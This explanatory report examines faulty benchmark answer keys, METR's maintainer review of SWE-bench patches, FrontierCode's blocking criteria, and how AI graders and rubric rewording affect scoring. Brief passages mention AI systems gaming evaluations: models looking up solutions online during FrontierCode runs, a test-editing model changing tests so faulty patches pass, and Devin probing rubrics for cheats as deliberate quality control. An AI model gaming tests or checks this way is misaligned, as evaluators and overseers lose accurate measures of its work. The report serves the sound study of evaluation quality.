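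Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators have looked for ways to find the suspicious ones. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, released on 1 December. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out those where all 12 gave the same answer but it differed from the key.

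There were 69 such questions. MMLU-Redux had already found errors in 34 of them, and Yue and Vance found errors in another 29, leaving six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question asked what happens to a country's net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase and the import cancel out when GDP is calculated.

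Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore an excellent sign of an error, but it missed most errors. All 12 models disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, so the other 51 (60%) would have gone unnoticed. An evaluator can use agreement among models to decide which questions to check first, but not to conclude that the other keys are correct.

The result also depends on the questions and the models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The study therefore flags a question for human review when the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. On harder material than MMLU, where models share more mistakes,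 a unanimous answer would be weaker evidence that the key is wrong.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a single AI auditor but with more safeguards. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, answered each question before rating the published answer key, and didn't see how other models had answered. It audited 612 questions: 445 on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models in the study got wrong, and 60 chosen at random from those that all had got right. A second AI reviewer then had to defend the key against each of the auditor's 136 objections, and 125 of the objections survived. Because both reviewers were AI models, they may share a misconception that a doctor would have caught.

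Wrong answer keys are common even in benchmarks that experts wrote recently. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, its benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and planned a full human review before publishing corrected scores.

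### What a ranking can bear

Benchmarks have been useful even though so many tests and answer keys are faulty. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he explains that benchmarks have succeeded because the order of models on a benchmark tends to hold up elsewhere even when their scores do not.

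His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what is in a photograph. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* reports that when researchers built a new set of test images for it in 2019, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Other researchers created ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

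Faulty tasks don't necessarily change how models rank. If no model can solve 82 of 500 tasks, every score shrinks by the same proportion, and a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks stays ahead of one that solves 85%. The ranking can change if the faults affect some models more than others, as in this invented example.

| | Sound tasks solved (of 418) | Faulty tasks passed (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
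| Model A | 376 | 0 | 75.2% |
| Model B | 355 | 41 | 79.2% |

Model A is better at the valid tasks, but model B was trained on half of the faulty ones and scores 4 points higher overall. The ImageNot experiment ruled out this possibility because the researchers trained every design themselves on the same images. Companies that build language models choose their own training data, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how those models rank.

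Corrected answer keys give Hardt some support. When the medical researchers removed all 125 disputed questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points and the order of the 12 models stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. The errors that Yue and Vance found in MMLU don't add support, because they could not have changed the order. All 12 models had given the same answers to those questions, so correcting the 61 keys where they were right raises every score by the same 1.1 points. Only errors in questions where the models disagree can affect the ranking, and a search for unanimous answers can't find those. The medical audit is the better test, because most of the questions it examined had divided the leading models.

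The result for SWE-bench is less favourable, because correcting its tests and scoring changed how agents ranked. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, also fixed faults in the program that read the test results. These changes altered 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the original tasks. On Verified, an Amazon agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55% to 54.2%, but after the changes they tied at 53.6%. With the stronger tests from SWE-ABS, the first-placed agent dropped to fifth and the second-placed agent moved up to first.

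These changes look dramatic partly because the agents were so close together. Amazon's lead was four tasks out of 500, and it disappeared when seven of its solutions and three of devlo's turned out to be wrong. A score of around 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the order of the leaders wasn't very reliable even before these corrections. Hardt's claim is more plausible for models that are far apart, and it is little help in choosing between the top three agents.

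The order also depends on the benchmark. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 language models, using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When evaluators simply ran the models on each benchmark, tau averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since one model may be better at science and another at common-sense questions, but it limits how much a single ranking can show about which model is better in general.

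A ranking is also not enough for some uses of these scores, because it only shows which models do better than others. OpenAI screened SWE-bench because it wanted to know how much models could do by themselves, and a company deciding whether to let a model fix bugs unsupervised needs to know how often its fixes are right.

The most direct way to test Hardt's claim on SWE-bench would be to remove the faulty tasks and rank the models again. Outsiders can't do this because, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI published the conclusions of its 2026 audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. In 2024, anyone could download the reviewers' labels and try a different rule for removing tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish what its auditors found, which unstated requirements its tests contain, how it checked for contamination, and, if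 some tasks are cleaner than others, a second score on the cleaner ones. He would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard, including one that OpenAI used to promote GPT-5.5 without disclosing what was in it.

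## Maintainers judge code that passed the tests: METR's study and FrontierCode

Code that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval to get into an open-source project. Maintainers, the developers who look after the project, read each proposed change (a patch) and either merge it into the main code or ask for changes. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported that maintainers accepted only about four in ten of the models' SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed the tests. Three months later, the company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to capture maintainers' judgement in criteria they write in advance.

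### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR paid the maintainers an hourly rate, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The bonus rewards careful reviewing, but it may also lead reviewers to raise more objections in order to look careful.

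The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and it used the other 31, which had failed, to check that assumption. The tests had failed a patch that was good enough to merge on only one of the 27 issues in this check. However, METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and OpenAI's audit had found many unfair tests among the hardest tasks.

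The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged before the study. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood when the issue was open. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which favours the models, since maintainers would often insist on tests in a normal review. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated from 0 to 100% how far the patch had got towards something they could merge.

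Maintainers received patches for the same issue in separate waves, so a maintainer might see the fifth attempt at a bug long after the first. Because graders' criteria can drift, METR checked whether acceptance rates changed across waves, controlling for model and issue. Acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no sign of a general shift in strictness, though the maintainers may still have changed what they objected to.

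The blinding was imperfect, as METR acknowledges. AI-written code has recognisable habits, and the human patches were already in projects the maintainers knew well. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries about AI-written contributions. Respondents didn't reject such code on principle, but their willingness to review it depended on factors such as a clear rationale and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A maintainer who recognised an AI patch might therefore have read it more sceptically, and one who remembered a human patch might have let it through. Either would make the models look worse by comparison.

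### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. Some patches that had passed every test were rejected because they didn't fix the problem. Lenient tests let such failures through, as SWE-ABS also found by using stronger tests.

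The reasons patches failed show progress that neither overall score would. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so test scores improved a lot while the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which gives GPT-5's developers something to work on. But the breakdown counts each patch only under its primary reason for failing, so the count for code quality leaves out patches that were both wrong and badly written.

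### Dividing by 68%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches (32 of 47), even though each had once been good enough to merge. Most of their objections seem to have been small. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge. METR treats the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and corrects for them:

corrected score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

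If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected score is 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

Across the five models, the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions averages 34.9 percentage points without the correction and 24.2 with it. The approximate rates below follow from those two gaps and the 68%.

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
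|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| With the correction | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

Before correction, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing that by 0.68 gives 58%, which leaves 42% that they would not merge. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

As a plain ratio, a corrected score of 50% says that maintainers accepted the model's patches half as often as the human ones. That needs no further assumptions. It takes several to read the 50% as the share of tasks on which the model's patch deserved merging. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general correction for AI graders, and it works for people too. With TPR and FPR as before (the shares of good and bad patches that graders accept),

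share accepted = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share),

and therefore

true share = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Dividing by 0.68 is the special case where TPR is 0.68 and FPR is 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the faults AI graders miss, makes a similar simplification for its own graders and calls it the "optimistic limit".

Suppose again that the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks. The true share could be quite different from 50%:

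| If maintainers accept | True share |
|---|---|
| 68% of good patches and no bad ones | 50% |
| 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones | 41% |
| 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones | 29% |
| 76% of good patches and no bad ones | 45% |
| 55% of the model's good patches and no bad ones | 62% |

The second and third rows matter most for weak models. If maintainers accepted one bad patch in ten, a model that never wrote a good patch would get a corrected score of 15%. The side check suggests that maintainers rarely accept code that fails the tests, but they may miss subtler faults more often, and nobody planted faulty patches to find out. The fourth row applies if a tenth of the human patches didn't deserve merging. The maintainers would then have been right to reject those, and would have accepted about 76% of the good ones. The last row applies if maintainers penalize sound code for the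 model's style.

### When the correction misleads

Correcting for rejected human patches makes sense if the rejections are noise, meaning that the maintainer would have accepted the same patch on another day. But standards also rise as a project matures, so a patch that was fine in 2019 may fall short now. In that case, the uncorrected gap of 34.9 points is the better figure for judging whether today's maintainers would merge a model's code. Repeat reviews could have separated the two explanations, but METR divided the scikit-learn patches between the study's two scikit-learn maintainers instead of having both review the same ones.

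The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, a 68% acceptance rate is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' formula for confidence intervals includes it. Applying the formula roughly to the average gap raises the standard error from 2.7 points to about 4.3, so the corrected gap could be anywhere from 16 to 33 points, which is still well above zero.

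Correcting every model's score with the same 68% creates another risk when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an AI grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Dividing every score by 0.68 can't change the order of two models, but it makes any unfair difference in the raw verdicts about 1.5 times as large. To rule out such a difference, an evaluator would need patches from each model that a careful panel had already judged to be good.

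### First attempts by older models

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments, and the human patches in the study were the final versions. Better prompting might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

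The three projects are a quarter of those in SWE-bench Verified. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person judged all the Sphinx patches and another judged all the pytest patches, so the results for those two projects can't separate a maintainer's strictness from the project's standards. A fair comparison would need a separate baseline for each project, but the 47 human patches would provide only about 16 for each.

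It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but that difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. The gap remains large even if a patch counts as a success whenever the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to merging, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met.

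### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

Human review of every patch takes a lot of time and has to be repeated for each new model. For FrontierCode, maintainers write the tasks and criteria once, and grading is then automatic. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) worked with more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so a model has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines, as a new contributor would.

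Programs check whatever they can. They test the code's behaviour and limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. They also run the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. An AI grader judges matters such as readability. When a patch solves the problem but names a function differently from the reference solution, another AI model adapts the tests. This would pass the correct SWE-bench solutions that failed because they lacked a function called `get_annotation`, but a model that can edit tests might also change them so that a faulty patch passes.

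Maintainers mark each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one that would stop them from merging the patch, and failing a single one gives the whole patch a score of zero. If the patch meets them all, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Here are two invented patches that add a time-zone setting to a calendar program:

| Criterion | Blocking? | Weight | First patch | Second patch |
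|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the right times | yes | 4 | met | met |
| Breaks no existing feature | yes | 2 | met | met |
| Leaves unrelated files alone | yes | 1 | not met | met |
| Includes a test that detects the old fault | no | 2 | met | not met |
| Follows the project's naming style | no | 1 | met | not met |

The first patch earns 9 of the 10 points but scores 0 because it fails the blocking criterion about unrelated files. The second earns 7 points and scores 70%. FrontierCode runs each model five times per task and averages the results, so a model that writes the first patch three times and the second twice scores (3 × 0 + 2 × 70) / 5 = 28%. If the maintainer had made the criterion non-blocking, the same five patches would average (3 × 90 + 2 × 70) / 5 = 82%. Making it blocking lowers the model's score by 54 percentage points, even though the criterion carries a tenth of the weight.

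A rule this severe makes sense if failing a blocking criterion is grounds for refusing the code. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project. The model has to create a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run to several lines, and a blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the message will be split. The objection is sound, but a maintainer could settle it with a single comment, and models in FrontierCode get no more chance to revise than those in METR's study did.

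The maintainers tested their criteria before scoring any models. Each maintainer tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the rubric would reject it. Each also had to write four solutions aimed at different scores. This process should catch many of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench, and PaperBench had no comparable check.

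It is less certain how well FrontierCode worked. Lu and colleagues say in one place that it has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassifications (which would include good patches that fail) than other leading benchmarks. The difference matters because a stricter benchmark can reduce false positives by rejecting more good work. The paper also says that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but reports no test of this. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well disagree about which criteria should block a merge. The obvious test is to have maintainers who didn't write the rubric review a mix of high-scoring patches and human ones without knowing which are which.

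### A benchmark from a company that sells coding agents

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and, as Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* describes, trains its own models, whose names begin with SWE. It ranks those models alongside competitors' models on FrontierCode. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* uses FrontierCode scores to promote a model available in Cognition's products. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in different agent software, including Devin, so a score partly reflects the software around the model.

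None of this shows that the ranking is biased. During quality control, Cognition also had its own agent, Devin, look for ways to cheat the rubrics, which, if anything, would close the loopholes Devin is best at finding. But a company that builds both a benchmark and a model may build the same idea of good code into both without intending to favour its model.

Even a modest revision can change the scores. In June 2026, Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026) reported scores of 51.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.8% for GPT-5.5 on the full set of 150 tasks. Under version 1.1, they scored 59.6% and 56.7%, and the gap shrank from 7 points to about 3. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs where the model looked up the solution online. That rule can only lower scores, so something else in the revision or the setup must have raised them.

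### A higher standard and a new order

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported how eight models did on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
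| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Each row describes the same model, so a lower score in the second column doesn't mean that the model got worse. Cognition's own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth, which suggests that the company didn't design the new version to favor it. SWE-2 may have been better suited to the old tasks than its rivals were, but the two scores alone can't show that. There is no simple conversion between scores on the two versions, because SWE-2 scored higher than Muse Wonder on version 1.1 and slightly lower on version 2.0.

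The new version has 43% more blocking criteria. Some of them test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a model should infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. OpenAI had counted tests for unrequested work as a fault in SWE-bench. The difference is supposed to be that a careful engineer could find the second bug by reading the code, whereas nobody could have guessed the two extra issues in the sympy task. Each maintainer decides where to draw that line, and a model that looks for related bugs also risks breaking a limit on which files it may change.

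The tasks now also come from 55% more projects and include security patches and speed improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

Extra blocking criteria would lower scores even if the tasks had stayed the same, and they would lower weaker models' scores more. Suppose each task goes from 7 blocking criteria to 10, an increase of 43%. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes 70% of tasks before the change (0.95⁷) and 60% after it (0.95¹⁰). A model that meets each one 90% of the time falls from 48% to 35%.

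The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the added criteria could explain. If the scores were pass rates and the new criteria were no harder than the old, Claude Opus 5.5 would drop from 54.6% to about 42% and SWE-2 from 50.0% to about 37%. Claude scored slightly higher than this estimate, while SWE-2 scored 13 points lower. The number of criteria therefore can't alone explain the new ranking. The harder tasks, the emphasis on thoroughness and SWE-2's particular weaknesses are all still possible explanations.

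### Separating new tasks from new criteria

An evaluator can measure how much of a drop in scores comes from the new criteria by regrading old outputs. She has the maintainers add the new kinds of criteria to the old tasks, then grades the models' saved outputs again. Those outputs are still fair attempts as long as the instructions stay the same, because the models never see the criteria.

She can also apply the old standard to the new tasks. This needs no new grading if the maintainers label which criteria they would not have included, or not made blocking, under the previous version. She then leaves those out and recalculates. Invented results for a model that fell from 50% to 24% might look like this:

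| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 50% | 38% |
| New tasks | 32% | 24% |

The new standard lowers the model's score by 12 points on the old tasks and 8 on the new ones. The new tasks lower it by 18 points under the old standard and 14 under the new one. The 26-point drop can't be split between the two changes in a single correct way, because the effect of each depends on the other, but the tasks clearly matter more in this example. She couldn't have known this from the 50% and the 24% alone, and FrontierCode's two published columns provide only the equivalent of those two scores for each model.

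Anchor tasks help the evaluator detect unintended changes. She keeps, say, 30 old tasks in the new version with their instructions and criteria unchanged. If saved outputs on those tasks get different scores, the automated grader has changed. If the saved outputs score the same but new outputs from the same model score worse, she should check the agent software or the model's settings. The anchors should range from easy to hard, since tasks that every model passes or fails can't show a change. She also has to keep them private. Thirty tasks will reveal only fairly large changes.

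She also needs to run both versions side by side for a while. METR (2026) did this when it revised its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, and it moved to different software for running the agents. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

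| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's estimate with either software. The new software lowered the estimate on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. The margins of error are wide (the 94 could be anything from 49 to 171), so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Across all the models it compared, METR attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to chance, and relatively little to the software.

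The revision also changed the trend, because it lowered estimates for older models such as GPT-4 and raised them for newer ones such as GPT-5. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An evaluator who charted old estimates for old models alongside new estimates for new models could mistake part of that revision for progress. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer available. Saved outputs can't fill that gap because withdrawn models never attempted the new tasks, so it's best to run both versions of the benchmark when the new one comes out.

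## Rewriting criteria for automated graders

PaperBench, HealthBench and FrontierCode all use an AI model for some of the grading. An automated grader can misread a criterion, as a person can, and evaluators usually respond by rewording it. The grader may then apply the new wording consistently but no longer measure what people had in mind. To check for this, evaluators have to compare the grader's verdicts with people's, preferably on outputs that weren't used in the rewording.

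### Rewording until the match stops improving

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, such as whether somebody could track a person's location through their AirPods. Each question has its own factual criteria, which one specialist drafted and another checked. Every rubric also has delivery criteria, such as tone and whether the answer gives more information than the question calls for.

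The specialist who drafted each rubric used it to grade one model's answer, and a second specialist checked the grades. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the same rubrics and give a short reason for each verdict. Where it applied a delivery criterion differently from the specialists, the researchers used its reasons to rewrite the criterion's description. They repeated this on random subsets of the questions until the correlation between Gemini's scores and the human scores stopped rising. The final correlation was 0.85 overall, 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.78 for the delivery criteria.

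Some of the rewriting turned a matter of judgement into a rule. For example, one delivery criterion requires the most important information to come first. Under the grader's instructions, an answer meets this criterion if its opening contains all of the most valuable facts marked as belonging there, or any of the most serious errors marked the same way. In the paper's worked example, a user describes a flawed method of deleting sensitive files, and the model's answer opens by calling the method "thorough". The answer loses 5 points for implying that the method is secure but gains 3 for putting the most important information first. The specialists also awarded those 3 points, so comparing their grades with the grader's could not have revealed the fault in the rule.

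Meiklejohn and colleagues describe only one set of hand-graded answers and don't mention holding any back, so they probably calculated the final correlations on answers they had already used to revise the wording. This matters less for the 0.96 correlation, because they revised only the delivery criteria this way.

Some of the 0.78 correlation could be luck. If an evaluator tests ten wordings, each with a true correlation of 0.75, on different random samples, the best will typically score about 0.83 with 50 answers per sample and about 0.78 with 450. Luck alone would have added little if the final figures cover all 450 answers. But this calculation leaves out another possible source of error, which is that a description can fit the answers that prompted it better than it fits new ones. The researchers have published their hand grades, and grading a hundred new answers would do much to settle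 the question.

A grader can also correlate well with the specialists without giving the same scores. If it scored every answer exactly 10 points higher than they did, the correlation would be perfect.

The grader's weaker agreement with people on delivery can affect comparisons between models. Delivery accounts for 13 of the 43 points in the worked example. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen 3, although they met similar shares of the positive factual criteria (88% and 83%). The older model committed 86% of the delivery faults that the rubrics penalize, and the newer one 34%. With the weights in the worked example, that difference alone is worth about 12 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the criteria on which the grader agrees least with people.

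### Clarifying criteria without human verdicts

Hand grading takes a lot of specialists' time, so it would be useful if disagreement among several AI graders could show which criteria need rewriting. Han and Kim tested this with five graders: three Claude models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate clauses. (HealthBench's 34 criteria were already separate.)
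2. The five graders apply every clause to a fifth of the material.
3. For each clause, the researchers count how often pairs of graders give different verdicts, and select the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the cases that split the graders and the graders' reasons. Where possible, it also gets examples that all five passed or all five failed.

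The graders then score the rest of the material under both the old and new rubrics. As a control, the editor also rewrites an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not selected. Human verdicts are used only at the end, to measure the result.

The researchers used news summaries rated by three experts, replies from HealthBench, and chat replies rated by three people. They measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it works for more than two graders. They measured the graders' agreement with people by rank correlation for the summaries and chat replies, and by macro F1 for HealthBench.

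| Material | Agreement among graders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| HealthBench replies | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Chat replies | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the news summaries met that standard, with a rise of 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting random clauses hardly changed alpha there, so the rise depended on which clauses the editor rewrote. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is consistent with a small gain but not with one as large as the rise in consensus might suggest.

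The HealthBench result is weaker evidence. The editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, affecting 15% of the cases, and physicians disagree with each other about many HealthBench cases. The fall in macro F1 was also not significant after correction for nine comparisons.

An invented example shows how graders can come to agree with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose two graders judge 100 lease letters on whether the letter "explains the fee". The verdict is obvious for 60 letters. The other 40 give the amount but not the reason for it. People and the first grader pass these, but the second grader fails them. An editor then rewrites the criterion to allow only one reading.

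| Criterion | Graders agree with each other | Graders agree with people, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Explains the fee" | 60% | 80% |
| "States the amount and the reason for it" | 100% | 60% |
| "States the amount" | 100% | 100% |

Under the original wording, the first grader agrees with people on all 100 letters and the second on 60, for an average of 80%. Either rewrite makes the graders agree with each other completely, but one lowers their average agreement with people and the other raises it. The editor can't tell from the graders' disagreement which rewrite is better. If it picks the right one half the time, agreement with people will average 80% over many such criteria, the same as before. An editor that could guess people's intentions more reliably would improve agreement, but there was no sign of this on the news summaries.

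Graders can also agree on an obviously wrong verdict. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave their graders an invented reply containing only questions to the user, which should fail HealthBench's criterion against asking follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained why the reply failed but marked the criterion as met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also marked it as met. Anyone who uses a grader's reasons to improve a criterion, as HelpBench's researchers did, should therefore check that the grader's verdicts follow from those reasons.

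### One plain rubric against more elaborate methods

Evaluators can also keep the criteria the same and change how they present them to the grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of doing this. The simplest is to put the whole rubric, the question and the answer into one prompt. In another, the grader judges parts of the rubric separately. In a third, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. A fourth uses DSPy, a program that tries variations of a prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error.

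The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts', as a percentage of the grading scale.

| Material | One plain rubric | Split into parts | Rewritten by a model | Optimised with DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Records of agents ordering DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

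The plain rubric was the cheapest method and was best or nearly best everywhere, but its advantage varied a lot. On the biology answers, the differences could easily be due to chance, and on the essays, only the optimised prompt was clearly worse. The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points compares the plain rubric with weaker graders, not with the other methods.

Smaller models did grade the biology answers more accurately when they judged one item at a time. The experts' lists for those answers had up to 22 items, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The study's models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer graders may perform differently. The result is also not an argument against rubrics like PaperBench's, because RAND compared ways of applying rubrics that experts had already written.

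The optimised prompts probably did badly because of the examples DSPy learned from. One model wrote answers intended to deserve a particular grade, and a second model graded them. After an expert had reviewed the answers, the researchers kept those where the second model's grade matched the intended one. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted these artificial answers too closely. After optimisation, four models had exactly the same error on the DNA records, which suggests that the new prompts led them all to give much the same grades.

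### Who should write the criteria?

A model can also write the whole rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares such rubrics with human ones, using 1,147 requests that each come with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. For 100 randomly chosen requests, two people and a Gemini model then used either these criteria or ones generated by Gemini to choose the better answer. The table shows how often their choice matched the recorded preference, which guessing would match 50% of the time.

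| | Human-written criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the criteria made a difference of about 30 points, whoever applied them, while replacing Gemini with a person gained only 7 to 9 points, so careful graders evidently couldn't make up for poor criteria.

One of the requests shows how a generated rubric can go wrong. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria require the answer to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated criteria test the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

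The size of the gap is uncertain because, with only 100 requests, the 61% could be anything from about 51% to 71%. The researchers also chose hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and some where AI graders had made several reasoning errors. Generated criteria would probably do better on ordinary requests.

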